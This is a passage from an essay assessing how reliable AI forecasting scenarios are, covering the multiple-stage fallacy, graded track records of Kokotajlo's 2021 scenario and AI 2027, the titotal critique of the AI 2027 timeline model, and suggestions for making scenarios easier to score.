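Taking earlier successes into account can change the estimate a lot. The government in the scheduling example is equally likely to be competent, with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, or not, with a 65 per cent chance. Somebody who had watched five steps succeed should be about 87 per cent sure that the government was competent, and should give the sixth step a 91 per cent chance. Before any step is taken, the chance of completing all six is about 41 per cent, rather than the 26 per cent that comes from giving every step the average chance of 80 per cent.

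Yudkowsky also cited jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as a very bad case of the fallacy. jefftk replies that he did estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he could see no other route with a serious chance of working. He concedes that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that those alone added up to 75 per cent. But he thinks the method is sound. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and he thinks they do much better that way than by guessing the total. That is true, but a business can check its estimate of each stage against what its customers actually do, while there are no past superintelligence treaties to check against.

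*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same reasoning to lists of alternatives, where the error can run in the other direction. If someone thinks of ten independent ways to rescue a path and gives each a modest 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 65 per cent. If the true figure for each is 3 per cent, it is only 26 per cent. The alternatives may also not be independent. For example, a treaty could rely on monitoring devices or on visiting inspectors, but a president who leaves the treaty will end both.

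Nobody expects all of Plan A to happen, and Plan A itself puts the chance that anyone will even attempt it at no more than 15 per cent. It is more useful to ask how much of a scenario can be wrong before its advice is wrong too, and past scenarios provide some evidence on that.

### How the 2021 scenario scored

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's first scenario. One grader marked them in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition and the occasional web search. The grader changed some marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, so the scoring was not independent.

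| Year | Predictions | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of predictions that were completely right fell from 78 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the third. With so few predictions, some of that fall could be chance, but accuracy was likely to decline as the story moved further from the facts its author started with.

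The grader was still impressed, because many of the predictions were hard to make. Before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5 × 10^25 operations, which the grader considered one of his best predictions. All the plainly wrong predictions had been at least speculative at the time. One was that the chip shortage would ease because the industry had built lots of new factories. The grader found only seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips of any use for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

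Claims about technology generally did better than claims about society. Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen the move from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write out notes before answering, and then to agents. He accepts that he was basically wrong to expect AI propaganda to divide the internet until liberals and conservatives were using separate technology by 2026. But he underestimated how many people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He predicted hundreds of millions, and he now puts the number in the billions.

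We should discount this record a little, since people still discuss the 2021 scenario because it turned out well. Suppose fifty people had written scenarios that year and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking this good by luck (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one would look this good is 92 per cent. Kokotajlo himself says he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

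The annual State of AI Report has a longer record that is less open to this objection, because each edition grades all the predictions made in the previous one. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48 per cent fully correct over only twelve months, compared with 54 per cent for Kokotajlo over three years. These rates don't show that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster, because the two lists differ in difficulty and were graded by different people.

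### AI 2027's first year

*AI 2027* was already famous when its first results came in, so it wasn't picked out afterwards for having been right. But the group that wrote it, the AI Futures Project, also graded it. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario on the quantitative measures. The project judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

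| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The single figure of 65 per cent depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, so the project averaged within each category first to keep compute from dominating. That gave results between 58 and 66 per cent. A plain average of the 15 predictions is 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The project had a sensible reason for its choice, which made its own forecast look worse, but someone else could have used the same data to report that AI 2027 was nearly on schedule.

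Uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, is the measure most central to the scenario and also the least certain. It got a grade of 17 per cent. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of the starting point. When AI 2027 came out, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The project now thinks it overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that uplift had only reached about that original estimate by the end of the year. One of the project's readers objected that most other evidence was self-reported, and that people using one model had reported speed-ups of anywhere from 30 to 700 per cent. The project replied that it wished it had better estimates.

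*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and sets its rapid takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of that pace, the takeoff would fall 32 to 51 months after publication (21 / 0.65 and 33 / 0.65), between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. It has since raised its estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, and later to between 70 and 90. Without the allowance for slower growth, 70 per cent would put the takeoff between October 2027 and March 2029, and 90 per cent between March 2027 and spring 2028.

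This calculation assumes that the difficult part of the scenario will run late by the same proportion as the easy part. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, whereas the takeoff depends on AI research speeding itself up, which had hardly begun. Kokotajlo made a similar point about his own record when he told Collier that AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead than the 2021 scenario but crosses more technological transitions. Some of the most important claims can't yet be graded. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that nobody can mark "the model was aligned" as right or wrong until something goes badly wrong.

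Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the same coding test by the end of 2025 (the actual score was 81) and underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. So the scenario's errors seem to have come at least partly from what well-informed people believed at the time, and not only from the story format.

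### The dispute over the timeline model

The dates in *AI 2027* also rested on a computer model, which a pseudonymous physicist called titotal criticised in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Part of the model extrapolated METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. This was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and in the model it doubled every four and a half months. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

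In that version, the time needed for *n* doublings is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

Sixteen doublings would take the time horizon from 15 minutes to about 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. At a steady pace they would take six years, but on the accelerating curve they take about three. The total time never exceeds 45 months, regardless of the number of doublings, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon before 2030 whatever the initial horizon is. One Reddit user set the initial horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still produced a median date of 2035 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers.

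The 10 per cent figure therefore matters a great deal. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45. But the original model used exactly 10 per cent in every simulation, and titotal found the arguments for that figure weak. A recent speed-up in the trend might be noise, for example, and many other curves would fit the same data.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) concedes a good deal. The group had offered money for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections moved the median in this part of the model, using Lifland's assumptions, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of such an AI arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to 30 per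 cent.

The project defends the accelerating curve, however, and says it should have given that curve more weight. Time horizons measure tasks by how long people need for them, so an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The project also argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes more new skills than going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks. These are good reasons to expect the trend to accelerate eventually, but they don't show that the acceleration should start now, or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the one before rather than 3 per cent less.

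The disagreement is partly about whether a weak model should guide decisions. titotal thinks people shouldn't base big decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and declined to offer an alternative. The project answers that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school is implicitly betting on how soon AI will change the profession, and the project argues that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right if readers know how flawed the model is. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the exchange for making the model "less wrong", but far more people read the story than followed the corrections.

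Errors in such models can make AI look too far away as well as too close. According to the project, correcting some key figures in an earlier model by Tom Davidson brought its median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. A model is a poor basis for a timetable if correcting its inputs can shift its forecast by ten years.

### Decades and institutions

All of these grades cover a few years and mostly technical events, while Plan A covers fourteen years and most of what it requires is political. Longer forecasts have a less encouraging record. On the 0-to-2 scale used to grade the 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had earlier averaged 0.82, though the grader called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead.

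In 1967 Herman Kahn, the scenario writer from RAND, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 with a panel of people from different technical fields, and they judged that fewer than half had happened. In computing and communications, about 80 per cent had. Chips had kept getting cheaper for decades, so a forecaster who trusted that trend got many predictions right.

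This gives some support to the parts of Plan A that extend trends in computing, but it is little evidence of whether a treaty between rivals would survive three American presidents. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting experts' political and economic forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The forecasts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Five years after Plan A's treaty, governments would still be raising the limit on AI capabilities, and the pause and the handoff would not yet have happened.

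Tetlock also tested whether scenario exercises improve such judgements, by asking experts to imagine in detail how different futures might come about. As they did so, more futures came to seem likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who had been the better forecasters, were the most affected, probably because they found it easier to imagine each story. As in the Istanbul result, detail made outcomes seem more likely, this time to people who were seriously trying to think about alternatives. Writing more scenarios therefore doesn't by itself correct the false confidence that comes from writing one.

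Scenario planning might improve decisions even if it makes probability estimates worse. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made the students less swayed by how a choice was worded. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that considering scenarios didn't consistently make experts more or less confident in their judgments of long-term transport investments. The experts liked an investment more after reading a scenario in which it did well and less after one in which it did badly, and after several scenarios they tended to prefer flexible investments. That preference would suit a government choosing AI inspection equipment, but neither experiment could show whether the decisions turned out well twenty years later.

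### Dates, order and decisions

A scenario can get the order of events right even if its dates are wrong, and it can give good advice even if both are wrong. The dates are the least reliable part. The 2021 scenario predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024 and that an AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten points out that both happened in late 2022. Those dates were too late, but the dates for new chip factories were too early, so moving every date by a couple of years in the same direction wouldn't have corrected them all.

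A scenario's order of events is more reliable where one step technically depends on another. A model has to write coherent text before it can usefully write notes to itself, and has to do that fairly well before it can work alone for hours. Kokotajlo got this sequence right. But he also expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. An AI did master Diplomacy, years earlier than in his story, but it hardly mattered. We can therefore be fairly confident that Plan A's monitoring devices have to exist before a strict treaty can work. We should be much less confident that a series of alarming AI models will lead to a treaty, because frightened governments could just as well race each other to build more advanced AI.

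The best evidence that scenarios are useful is what people discovered while writing them. Writing Plan A led its team to change their priorities when they noticed that their treaty needed equipment nobody had built. In 2021 Kokotajlo reached the point in his story where millions of people were talking to chatbots, and had to ask what the chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies would train them to answer. He told Collier that he thought of the question only because he had written that far. AI companies later had to decide what their models should say about this. These examples come from the writers themselves, so they show that the exercise can help, but not how often it does or whether writing an ordinary policy memo would have led to the same questions.

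A scenario's advice can still be sound even if its dates are far off, because many decisions don't depend on exact probabilities. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save it $10 billion if AI automated programming by the end of 2027 (both sums are invented). The preparations would be worth paying for at any probability above 10 per cent, so it wouldn't matter whether the chance was 55 per cent, the original timeline model's figure, or 30 per cent, the corrected one. But a student who had resolved to leave law school if the chance was above 50 per cent would have left because of mistakes in the model. titotal sensibly advises preferring plans that would still be acceptable if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong. The AI Futures Project agrees, but adds that such plans also have to work if AI arrives early.

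### Making a scenario easier to check

Writers can put their probabilities in a table at the end of the scenario. The most useful entries are the chance of each step if the earlier ones have succeeded, and the main alternative if it fails. Readers can then multiply the chances and see where they disagree. If a writer has several scenarios of which at most one can happen, their probabilities should add up to no more than 100 per cent. A writer who gives three such scenarios chances of 60, 50 and 40 per cent has to reduce them, perhaps to 40, 33 and 27 if there are no other possibilities.

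Asking for counts instead of percentages can help too. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many men out of a hundred were in each group, only 25 per cent did. A scenario writer could imagine a hundred versions of the next ten years and ask in how many the two governments sign a treaty, then in how many of those the treaty lasts until 2040, a number that can't sensibly be larger than the first.

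Writers should also say which assumptions their advice depends on. In Plan A, it would matter little if China built its overseas data centres in Brazil instead of Canada, but a way to train superintelligence on a few chips would matter a great deal. A short list of the findings that would make the writers withdraw their advice would be more useful than more footnotes.

Outside reviewers are most useful when they can see the calculations and have a reason to look for mistakes. AI 2027 had plenty of reviewers, but the bug in its model remained until titotal and others went through the published code. The $500 payments were good value. It would be better still to have someone outside the project do the grading, under rules fixed before the results came in. Those rules would have to specify how to average the results, since that choice alone moved AI 2027's grade between 58 and 84 per cent.

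A scenario should include the dates on which its predictions will be scored. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, goes further and states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. When forecasts include probabilities, graders can also use a standard penalty, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent is penalised 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which discourages both vagueness and overconfidence.

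Plan A is harder to score than *AI 2027* because most of its predictions are about what would follow if the United States adopted the plan. If no president adopts it, nobody will find out whether China would have signed or how many chips it would have hidden. Plan A could still attach dates and probabilities to the parts that don't depend on adoption. For instance, it could give the probability that engineers will build, by the end of 2027, a monitoring device that a team of professional attackers fails to fool, or that auditors working only from sales records can find 98 per cent of the chips in one cooperative country. Testing these predictions would cost little compared with a treaty, and a bad result would come early enough to change the plan.
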